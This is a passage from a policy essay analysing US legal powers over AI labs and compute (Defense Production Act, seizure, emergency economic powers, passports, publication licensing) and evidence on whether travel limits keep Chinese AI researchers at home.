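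The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has documented that officials have barely used it since. Before a president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips are scarce, but the Pentagon already rents computing from four large cloud companies, so a president would struggle to justify the last finding unless the Pentagon's needs grew enormously.

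A company that wilfully disobeys a DPA order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a trivial sum for a frontier lab, but the executives responsible could go to prison for up to a year. Most companies would therefore obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can do within days.

### Changing the terms or the product

When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, it might have wanted to use Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, or to make Anthropic retrain Claude to refuse less. Rozenshtein thinks the law treats these demands very differently, because the Act is much clearer about redirecting existing products than about making companies create new ones.

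If the government only wanted to drop the contract terms, it could argue that Claude's weights would stay the same and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells an unrestricted Claude to nobody. Commerce Department regulations give the company some support, because they let a seller reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. But Commerce can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side would be sure to win, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Even if the government won, Claude would keep the refusals built into its weights.

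A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies have claimed that they can require companies to accept contracts for things the companies do not ordinarily make. Baker answers that if Congress meant to grant this power, it should have said so clearly. The government's best argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. But the FBI relied on an old procedural law. The DPA gives the government a stronger starting point because its purpose is to direct companies.

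Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. If a lab's training decisions resemble an editor's choice of articles, the government would be making the lab express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some automated selection of posts as protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

Rozenshtein also expects judges to apply the "major questions doctrine", under which a vague statute does not give the executive a power of great economic or political importance. His example is the ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs. But in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A company resisting a DPA order would do better to argue from the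 Act's wording than to depend on the doctrine.

### How long the Act will last

The DPA was in force on 4 December 2026, but most of it was due to expire a week later. Congress has always given the Act an end date and has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

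The latest extension of the Defense Production Act, part of a stopgap spending law, moves the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The House passed the stopgap by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and Trump signed it the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 22 October, he used the Act to allow federal funding of oil projects, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

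Congress had not agreed on another extension by early December. The White House wanted a stopgap that could run until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, but Democrats were divided over whether to use the deadline to restrict money for the war in Iran. A separate bill would renew the DPA for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

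If the Act lapsed, officials could not issue new priority orders for compute. Four of its sections would remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One protects companies that break a private contract to obey an order under the Act. Another gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under government-sponsored agreements, which might help labs that wanted to coordinate on safety.

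### Seizure without Congress

On 8 April 1952, hours before a planned strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman feared a strike would leave them short of weapons. The mills' managers stayed in their jobs but worked under government orders.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle strikes and decided against it. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks.

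Courts today mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the same case. He thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised what he does, weakest when he acts against its wishes, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing.

The DPA did contain a power to requisition property when Truman acted. His lawyers admitted that he had not used it and called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953 but kept the priority power, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. If a president now sent officials to remove chips from a data centre and called it an "allocation", he would have to explain why Congress had once thought that requisitioning needed a separate power. He could argue that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding its use, but his position under Jackson's test would still be weak.

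Narrower seizure laws remain. A 1948 law on the military draft lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for goods for the armed forces, but it covers "articles or materials", which a data centre mostly doesn't produce. The Communications Act lets him take over wire communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. Data centres are connected to those networks, but their main work is computing, so a court would have to interpret the law broadly to include them. Both laws require the government to pay the owner. The war in Iran would not give the president the missing authority, since the Korean War did not make Truman's order lawful.

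### Paying the owners

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". The rule applies to chips as much as to land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to support prices. The Court held that this was a taking and that the government could not avoid paying by calling it a condition of selling raisins.

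Trade secrets can count as property too, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so the government would probably have to pay for model weights it seized. Under the same decision, however, a company has a much weaker claim to compensation if it submits secret data for a licence knowing that the regulator may use them. A law that required labs to deposit their weights before releasing a model could therefore give the government a copy for very little money.

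Compensation is usually the market price of what the owner lost, and owners normally sue for it afterwards in a special court. A promise of payment does not make an unauthorised seizure lawful. Truman's seizure failed even though the steel companies could have claimed compensation.

Congress could pass a law to nationalise a lab outright and pay for it. Buying Anthropic at its proposed share price would cost about a sixth of annual federal spending. Ackerman's plan to confiscate AI companies without payment fails because the DPA no longer contains a general power to requisition property, and because Congress could not remove the duty to pay by passing another law. Congress can make companies forfeit assets for a crime, as the superintelligence bill would, but it cannot punish them for something that was legal when they did it.

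### Half a company's chips for a year

Suppose the president orders an American cloud company with a million H100 chips to hand over half of them for a year.

If "hand over" means that the government physically takes the chips, the order would require a new law. It has a much better chance if the company keeps the chips in its own buildings and runs government work on them. Officials could fill half of the company's capacity with priority orders for computing services, or use the allocation power to reserve it. The DPA is strongest when officials ask for a service the company already sells, as they would here. The order would still be far larger than the purchases officials ordinarily make under the DPA, and it might not survive if the DPA lapses on 11 December.

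Compensation would be manageable. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, the bill would be:

500,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $8.8 billion

The company would probably get this sum whether the government paid it as a customer or a court awarded it for a taking. It would be less likely to be compensated for falling behind competitors in the meantime. When the government takes property for a limited time, courts usually award rent but not losses of this kind. They made a partial exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), after the Army had taken over an entire laundry in Omaha and its regular customers had gone elsewhere.

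When the government requisitions property, the people hurt most might not be compensated. In 1918 it requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a company called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia no compensation. An AI lab that rented chips from a cloud company could be in the same position if the government requisitioned them, because the government might have to pay only the cloud company.

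### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president act against a threat to the United States that comes mainly from abroad. The president must first declare a national emergency, and may then block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transaction, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. The Supreme Court noted in the tariff case that dozens of these emergencies are still in force. To end one against the president's wishes, Congress needs enough votes to override a veto.

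IEEPA would do little to help a president take compute from an American company that used it for American customers. If a Chinese lab rented some of the chips, he could stop the rental, because the lab would have an interest in the contract. He could also freeze a foreign owner's chips, but that would not transfer ownership to the government. IEEPA allows confiscation only from foreigners who have taken part in an attack on the United States or in armed hostilities against it.

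The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president no power over travel. It exempts transactions that are an ordinary part of a trip abroad, such as buying a ticket or paying for a hotel.

### The tax on data centres abroad

In *Learning Resources*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute. The government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, and it could not name a statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Court also noted that no earlier president had read IEEPA to allow tariffs in almost half a century.

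The case concerned imports, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to a tax on American companies that build data centres in Finland or Canada. Only Congress could impose such a tax, and the bill would have to start in the House of Representatives, which the Democrats will control from 3 January 2027.

Trump might have more power to ban these projects than to tax them. IEEPA lets a president prohibit transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency, and an American company that builds in Finland has to deal with Finnish landowners and contractors. He would need to name a foreign threat, though courts seldom question that judgement. The government told the Supreme Court that tariffs must be allowed because they are milder than the bans IEEPA permits. The majority replied that the power to tax is different in kind from the power to ban, not a weaker version of it.

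Trump's own proposal combines the two, since he said companies could build abroad if they paid. A ban with an expensive exemption would raise money as a tax does, and a court could well treat it as a tax. Export controls would not easily avoid this problem. The Commerce Department could refuse licences for chips going to American-owned sites abroad, but the export-control law forbids it to charge a fee for handling an application.

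Congress would also have to design the tax carefully. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a charge on chips shipped from Texas to Finland would be invalid. An annual tax on data centre buildings might count as a "direct tax", which Congress must divide among the states according to population. A tax on the profits from foreign data centres would be legally safer.

### Passports and the right to leave

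American citizens generally need a valid passport to leave the country, so a government that can refuse passports can keep people at home. In the early 1950s, the State Department refused passports to people whose politics it distrusted, including Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology who campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 1952 he wanted to attend a meeting in London on the structure of proteins, a subject on which he was a leading expert. The department refused him a passport, saying the trip would not be in the country's "best interests". It gave him one for a shorter period later that year, but officials kept making difficulties for him until he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954.

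The Supreme Court restricted this practice in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). Rockwell Kent, a painter, had refused to say under oath whether he was a communist, and the State Department would not process his passport application without an answer. The justices held, by five votes to four, that freedom to travel is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. They did not decide how far Congress could limit that freedom, because they found that Congress had never authorised the secretary of state to refuse passports over beliefs and associations.

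Congress had by then made it a crime for members of registered communist organisations to apply for a passport. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it applied to all members, regardless of how active they were or why they wanted to travel. A member could have gone to prison for applying for a passport to visit a sick relative.

The federal government can more easily bar all Americans from visiting a country than stop selected Americans from leaving the United States. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court let the State Department refuse to approve passports for travel to Cuba. The secretary of state could declare American passports invalid for travel to China, but that would also stop tourists and importers, and AI researchers could still meet their Chinese colleagues in Singapore.

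The government's strongest precedent is *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee had worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), then announced a campaign to expose its officers abroad. The secretary of state revoked his passport, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision by seven votes to two. It read the Passport Act of 1926 as allowing revocation when a person's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. The State Department did not have to give Agee a hearing before it acted, as long as he could have one promptly afterwards.

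An official might use *Agee* against an engineer who planned to carry a frontier model's weights to Beijing. Using it against one who wanted to speak at a conference, or even take a better job, would be much harder, because Agee himself had declared that he would do harm. A rule like China's, under which officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, would more closely resemble the law in *Aptheker*. Congress would have to authorise it, and it would have a better chance in court if it covered only people with access to weights, applied only to certain destinations, and gave each person a quick appeal. Such a law might survive, because the Supreme Court has become less protective of foreign travel since 1964.

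Foreign researchers have less protection. An old immigration regulation lets officers stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy might use her "technical or scientific training" against American defence, though she can ask for a hearing. So the government could have a clearer legal basis for keeping a Chinese engineer in the country than for keeping an American one, although many people worried about espionage would prefer the Chinese engineer to leave.

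### Secrecy duties

The government can impose much stricter limits on people who agree to them. To see classified information, a person must sign a lifelong promise to protect it. Some agencies also require clearance holders to get approval for private trips abroad, not just report them. Someone who ignores these rules can lose her clearance and therefore her job, but border officers do not stop her for that reason alone. Judges rarely question the refusal of a clearance, and the Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one.

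Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the agency review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his profits for breaking that agreement, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

Most AI researchers have made no such agreement with the government. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They therefore can't classify a training method that a lab invents with its own money, which is the lab's trade secret. The Pentagon could make clearances a condition of its contracts with labs, but a lab could then keep its cleared staff in a separate team and leave everyone else free to travel. To cover researchers without clearances, Congress would have to restrict private research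 as broadly as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did.

### Publishing research and code

A researcher who never travels can still publish what she knows online. American export rules mostly do not cover information that its owner has already published, so to stop her, the government would have to require permission before publication. Courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and treat it with great suspicion.

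As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The government classed encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in May 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. They objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed little supervision by the courts.

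The victory in *Bernstein* left no binding appeal ruling, because the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999 to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what code does.

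A paper that explains how to train a model more cheaply would have strong First Amendment protection, since it consists of ideas that people read. Training code would have some protection. Model weights are the hardest case, because a person can learn almost nothing from reading a file of a trillion numbers, and the file is useful mainly for running the model. A court could uphold a licence requirement for publishing a dangerous model's weights but reject one for publishing the paper about the model. It would be more likely to uphold the requirement if officials had to decide quickly and a judge could review a refusal.

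The table sets out the authority for each measure, including the export controls described earlier.

| Measure | Legal basis | Main obstacle | Need for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make labs report on training and safety tests | DPA information power | The Act expires after 11 December 2026 unless renewed | Only to renew the Act |
| Buy an existing AI service before other customers | DPA priority power | The same expiry date | Only to renew the Act |
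| Remove a lab's contract restrictions | DPA allocation power | It may count as demanding a new product | Possibly |
| Force a lab to retrain its model | DPA, on a broad reading | New product; free speech | Probably |
| Reserve half a company's compute for a year | DPA priority and allocation powers | Barely tested at this scale; the government must pay | Probably only to renew the Act |
| Take away the chips or nationalise the company | No general power today | *Youngstown*; compensation | Yes |
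| Confiscate a law-abiding company without payment | None | Fifth Amendment | A new law would not be enough |
| Stop a Chinese lab from renting chips | IEEPA; export controls for some sites abroad | IEEPA needs a declared emergency; the reach of export law is disputed | Probably not |
| Tax data centres abroad | Congress's power to tax | *Learning Resources*; no tax on exports | Yes |
| Keep foreign staff away from model weights | Export controls on deemed exports | Licences and delays for employees | No |
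| Require selected citizens to get travel approval | None outside clearances and similar duties | *Kent* and *Aptheker* | Yes, with narrow limits |
| Revoke one person's passport | Passport Act of 1926 | Likely serious damage to security or foreign policy | No |
| Stop a foreign researcher from leaving | Immigration law | She can ask for a hearing | No |
| Impose secrecy duties on lab staff | Clearances and government contracts | Staff must agree; private research is not classified | Yes, for staff outside government work |
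| Require a licence to publish AI research | Current export rules mostly exclude published work | First Amendment | Yes, and courts might still reject it |

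## Whether travel limits keep knowledge in a country

Stopping an AI engineer from leaving keeps her knowledge in the country only if that knowledge does not get out some other way, and the country gains overall only if the rule does not deter more people than it keeps. China's travel approvals are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, so the available evidence comes from earlier migration, an American attempt to keep a rocket scientist from leaving, and the Soviet Union's closed cities.

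### The case for free movement

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may limit that right for only a few purposes, including national security. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets the right to leave a country in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). Its interpretation does not bind governments, but lawyers usually start from it. The right covers short trips as well as emigration, whatever the traveller's purpose. Any restriction must follow precise criteria and be the least intrusive measure that would work, and officials must decide quickly and give reasons. One of the committee's examples is close to the AI case, since it says a state may not keep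 someone in the country merely because she holds "State secrets". The committee also objects to rules that make travellers produce a supportive statement from an employer, or that stop relatives from travelling together.

China's reported approval requirement fits poorly with this, because officials select people for their importance rather than for what they plan to do abroad. Beijing could argue that the word "merely" allows limits based on a real risk, and that having to ask permission is less restrictive than a ban. The second argument depends on how often officials refuse, which outsiders do not know.

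There is also a practical case for letting scientists travel. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) links moves abroad to a lasting rise in citations of a researcher's work. The number of papers the researcher publishes soon returns to the level of colleagues who stayed at home, so the benefit seems to be better or better-known work rather than more of it. Researchers who return also connect Indian science to foreign networks. The typical first move comes seven years after a researcher's first paper, which is roughly when an AI engineer might become valuable enough to be put on a list like China's.

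Some of this benefit would probably have come anyway, because good scientists get more offers from abroad. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) describes a similar problem in its data on migrant scholars, whose field, career stage and home country may affect both whether they move and whom they work with. A week at a conference also gives a scientist much less contact with foreign science than a job abroad does.

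The most serious objection is that travel limits could leave a country with fewer researchers. A student in Beijing who expects to need permission later has a reason to leave now, before she knows anything worth protecting. A Chinese researcher in California has a reason not to go home if she might be unable to leave again. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 leading researchers emigrate from China each year and 100 return. A rule that stops half of the departures keeps ten people, but the country loses ten if the rule also deters one in ten of those who would have returned. A country with many more returnees than emigrants can easily lose more researchers than it keeps.

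Chinese scientists already have other reasons to prefer working abroad. According to ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), they complain online about censorship, corruption in grant awards and compulsory classes on "Xi Jinping Thought".

### Where leading AI researchers work

China was keeping more of its AI researchers well before Bloomberg reported the travel approvals. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI research, and traced their authors' education and employers. It followed the method that MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, had used for the 2019 and 2022 conferences.

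Two other studies follow particular groups. MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment looked up where those 100 people were six years later. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covers seven papers and 356 authors.

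| Study | People studied | Main result | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | Almost 4,000 NeurIPS authors in 2025 | 68% of those with a first degree from China worked there, up from about a third in 2019 | American frontier labs publish less of their work |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin authors working in the US in 2019 | 87 were still in the US, 10 were in China and 3 were elsewhere | Leaves out people who arrived after 2019 or never came |
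| Hoover Institution | 356 DeepSeek authors, 271 of them with known affiliations | 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions; 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China | Starts from a Chinese company's own authors |

Most Chinese researchers stay in America in the Carnegie study and go home in the Hoover study, mostly because the two studies start with different groups. A researcher who moved from Tsinghua to Stanford and then to Google could easily be in the Carnegie group, but she would not have written a DeepSeek paper. Neither study shows how likely a typical Chinese researcher in America is to return. The Economist comes closer, because it started with a whole conference. It found that 28% of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had gone back by 2025, compared with 12% in 2019.

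The Carnegie group also has only 100 people. If they were a random sample of a much larger population, the true share staying could plausibly be from about 79% to 92%.

Counting how many researchers leave or return can obscure the most important ones. One of the ten who returned to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, the Chinese model that Anthropic later compared with its own. If officials had restricted travel for a list of important people, they would have missed Yang, who left China as a new graduate. If they had somehow listed him and kept him in China, he would not have learned what he did at Carnegie Mellon.

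DeepSeek shows that China can also train such people at home. Ten of the 31 authors who appear on all seven of its papers have worked only at Chinese institutions. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1, DeepSeek's best-known model, had a foreign degree. Both findings can be true because someone can work at a foreign institution without taking a degree there. But the 80 DeepSeek authors who have had an American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, so foreign experience seems to have been useful even to DeepSeek.

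Beijing achieved most of this with better universities, a strong job market and generous offers. Its Qiming Plan, for example, offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. That success makes it harder to justify compulsion as the least intrusive measure. The best counterargument is that pay for leading engineers has risen sharply, and an American lab can now outbid almost any Chinese employer for the few people it wants most.

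The United States faces a different risk: that fewer people will come. A country can lose more knowledge when foreign students stop coming than when its professors leave. Stanford HAI reports that a 12-month average of net arrivals of leading AI authors and inventors fell from about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. Its data do not identify talent inside China, so they are a poor guide to movement between China and the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that more of China's best students now stay in China.

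### Departures after the China Initiative

In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to investigations of many academics. Several prominent cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022. The initiative is a test of whether treating scientists as a security risk drives them away, though it did not ban travel.

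The main study, *Caught in the crossfire* by Xie, Lin and colleagues, used the institutional addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to find people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later gave an address abroad. It found 19,955 such departures between 2010 and 2021, according to China Daily. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period, and the share going to China rose from 48% to 67%, according to ICAS's *Coming Home*.

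The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions says in its summary of the study that departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began. That increase alone is little evidence of cause, because departures had already been growing by 6.6% a year since 2010. About 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and at the same growth rate about 1,800 would have left in 2021. If the 75% increase is from 2018 to 2021, the actual number in 2021 was about 800 higher. On this simple comparison, at most those 800 departures could be attributed to the Initiative.

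The true effect may be smaller. The pandemic disrupted travel and careers in the same years, and China was spending heavily on science and offering high salaries and prestige. The number of Chinese scientists in America had also grown, so more would have left even if the share leaving had stayed the same. A better test would compare them with Indian scientists in the same fields, who faced the same pandemic but much less suspicion.

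A survey gives more direct evidence of fear. Of the scientists of Chinese descent who responded, 61% had considered leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding applications for federal grants. These figures don't show how many will leave, and most China-born scientists still meant to stay. But the loss of grant applications hurts American science even if nobody moves. China Digital Times' *Geopolitical Currents Dissuade Chinese Tech Talent Emigres* (2025) describes a Chinese study that lists "baseless accusations and suspicions" in America as one of several reasons why scientists return to China.

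The Initiative probably pushed some scientists out, but it does not seem to have caused a large exodus from AI, since 87 of Carnegie's 100 researchers stayed throughout the period. For most of them, good jobs at American companies and universities evidently outweighed the suspicion.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised the American military during the Second World War and applied for citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he had been a communist, which he denied.

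Qian then decided to go to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers arrested him and held him for about two weeks. The government began proceedings to deport him but also forbade him to leave, partly so that the secrets he knew would go out of date. For five years he had to stay in the Los Angeles area under surveillance. During that time he wrote a textbook, *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954). The government let him leave in 1955, during talks with Beijing about Americans held in China, and he sailed that September.

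In China he took charge of missile research. The country launched its first ballistic missile in 1960 and its first satellite ten years later. Soviet engineers and a Soviet missile design also contributed a great deal, so nobody can say how much longer China would have taken without him.

The detention achieved its narrow aim, because what Qian knew about American weapons in 1950 was out of date by 1955. But he also knew how to choose problems, train engineers and run a large research programme, and that knowledge was still useful. The American government had made a larger mistake earlier, when it made Qian, who had wanted to become an American, want to leave. An engineer at DeepSeek would be in a weaker position than Qian, since she would have no other government bargaining for her release. That makes a Chinese exit ban easier to maintain than the American one was, but it also gives Chinese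 researchers abroad more reason to think carefully before they return.

In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou question whether scientists' returns to China are as damaging as people assume. They argue that China can also benefit from its scientists while they work abroad, and that bringing them home may not be in its best interest. Researchers at a foreign university keep learning from it, while the knowledge they bring back if they return slowly goes out of date.

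### Soviet weapons scientists

The Soviet Union is the best case for restriction. In 1946 it established a nuclear weapons centre at Sarov, a town east of Moscow, which it fenced off, removed from maps and later called Arzamas-16. Scientists there needed permission to leave the town, let alone the country. In return they got interesting work, prestige, and better housing, food and pay than most Soviet citizens.

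The system worked as intended for more than four decades. No leading Soviet nuclear weapons designer is publicly known to have defected to the West during the Cold War. The authorities also kept restricting people long after their work had ended. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access to secret work in 1968. In 1975 the government still refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo, saying he knew state secrets. He was by then a prominent dissident, so secrecy may have been an excuse.

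Secrets got out even under this system. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a biological weapons institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during an approved business trip to Paris in 1989 and revealed how large the secret Soviet programme was. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, gave the CIA thousands of pages of documents between 1979 and 1985 without needing to leave the city.

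When the Soviet economy collapsed, controlling exits became harder and more important. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. The exit control clearly worked in that case, although analysts think North Korea later built a missile based on a design from the specialists' bureau. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, which gave them a reason to stay that did not depend on exit controls.

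The Soviet system worked partly because the state was the only employer, nearly everyone was barred from leaving, and scientists published very little about their weapons. A bomb design also stays useful for decades, so keeping its designer in the country for 20 years protects valuable knowledge. China could create similar conditions for a few hundred people by moving them into a secret programme. This would be much harder at companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba, which compete for staff, release models publicly and work on methods that may be obsolete within two years. However, because these methods are short-lived, delaying an engineer's travel by a year or so may protect most of what they know.

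### Recruitment, conversation and coercion

Travel rules are most useful against recruitment, because they can stop engineers from taking jobs abroad. Conferences give recruiters many people to approach. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts attendance at NeurIPS in 2025 at about 25,000, and Tsinghua University had more accepted authors there than any other institution. But recruiters can also reach researchers at home, so a rule that covered only permanent moves would have much of the same effect and leave people free to attend conferences, if officials could tell the two kinds of trip apart.

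Conversation is harder to judge because knowledge travels in both directions. Lee, an academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, says the tacit knowledge that moves with a researcher includes how to choose the most useful research questions. An engineer who stays in Hangzhou cannot share such judgement in person with researchers abroad or learn it from them. If Chinese labs are still some months behind the best American ones, they probably have more to learn from these conversations than to lose. The balance would change in areas where they lead, such as getting good results from limited hardware.

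In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, expects students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs to become less mobile, while elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the means to cross borders. Li says "the tacit layer" of knowledge stops moving as a result. China's travel approval requirements could reverse part of this pattern, since they reportedly single out the elite.

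Staying at home prevents coercion abroad, which covers arrest, threats and forced searches by foreign governments on their own soil. The danger is real enough to worry travellers. Chinese engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officers had taken and searched their or their colleagues' electronic devices. But a company can deal with much of this danger by sending staff abroad with empty laptops and clear legal advice.

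### What a travel rule leaves open

Chinese labs willingly share much of what they know with people abroad. DeepSeek has described its main methods in published papers. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models, which they can download. The labs' tacit knowledge stays in the country, and it becomes more valuable to a rival once everything else is public.

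Remote work is a harder problem for travel limits. An engineer in Shanghai could advise a foreign company by video or log in to its machines under another name. China's export rules may forbid this, but border checks will not detect it. Hackers can also steal knowledge without the engineer's cooperation. A hacker who gets into a lab's internal messages may find years of notes on what worked, including some of the know-how that was never published. Better computer security would protect those records, whatever rules apply to the staff.

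The same gaps limit American measures against Chinese researchers. Zwetsloot argues in *China's Approach to Tech Talent* that unilateral American restrictions on Chinese talent will generally fail to stop technology transfer. He adds that Chinese officials see America's ability to attract and keep Chinese researchers as a serious obstacle to their ambitions. If so, broad American restrictions would help remove that obstacle.

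### How to tell whether China's rules work

A fall in the number of leading researchers leaving China after May 2026 would be weak evidence by itself that the travel rules kept them there. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) reports that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19% worldwide this year. Suppose 100 AI researchers left Chinese companies in the year before the rules and 70 in the year after. The worldwide trend alone would have reduced the number to about 81, so the rules might explain 11 of the 30 fewer departures.

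The share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who work in China has a similar problem. It rose by about 3.3 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025 and, on that trend, would reach roughly 75% in 2027 even without a travel rule. The 2026 conference comes too early to help much, because authors submit their papers in the spring and many would have chosen their employers long before Bloomberg's report.

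Better evidence would come from comparing people whom the rules probably cover with similar people whom they probably do not:

- **Departures:** Researchers could follow authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, along with authors of similar age and reputation at Chinese universities or smaller companies. If the rules work, departures should fall more in the first group.
- **Returns:** The share of Chinese researchers with new foreign doctorates who go home should not fall. A drop at the companies that Bloomberg named, but not at other Chinese employers, would suggest that the rules were putting people off.
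- **Early exits:** Chinese students who are about to graduate should not become more likely to go abroad.
- **Conference travel:** Organisers could count how many papers from each company had an author in the room. Visa refusals would also reduce attendance, so the count should exclude authors whom the host country turned away.

The effect of travel limits is harder to measure because the list is secret, so outsiders would have to guess who is on it. The numbers are also small. If 2% of DeepSeek's 356 authors would normally move abroad each year, that is about seven people. A rule that halved departures would prevent three or four, too small a change to distinguish from chance in a single year.

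Even a clear fall in departures would show only that people had stayed. Simon (2026) argues in a Quincy Institute brief that skilled people give a country an advantage only when its institutions can turn their skills into knowledge and products. To tell whether the rules had kept an advantage in China, researchers would need to know whether foreign labs took longer to copy Chinese methods after May 2026, and whether the engineers who stayed were still producing methods worth copying.

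## Whether state control makes advanced AI safer

Travel limits do not stop hackers from copying a model's weights over the internet. Aschenbrenner and others think a state-run programme would guard the weights better than companies do. They also think it could develop AI more carefully, because it would have no American competitors. Opponents expect such a programme to provoke China and to give a few officials dangerous power.

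### Theft of model weights

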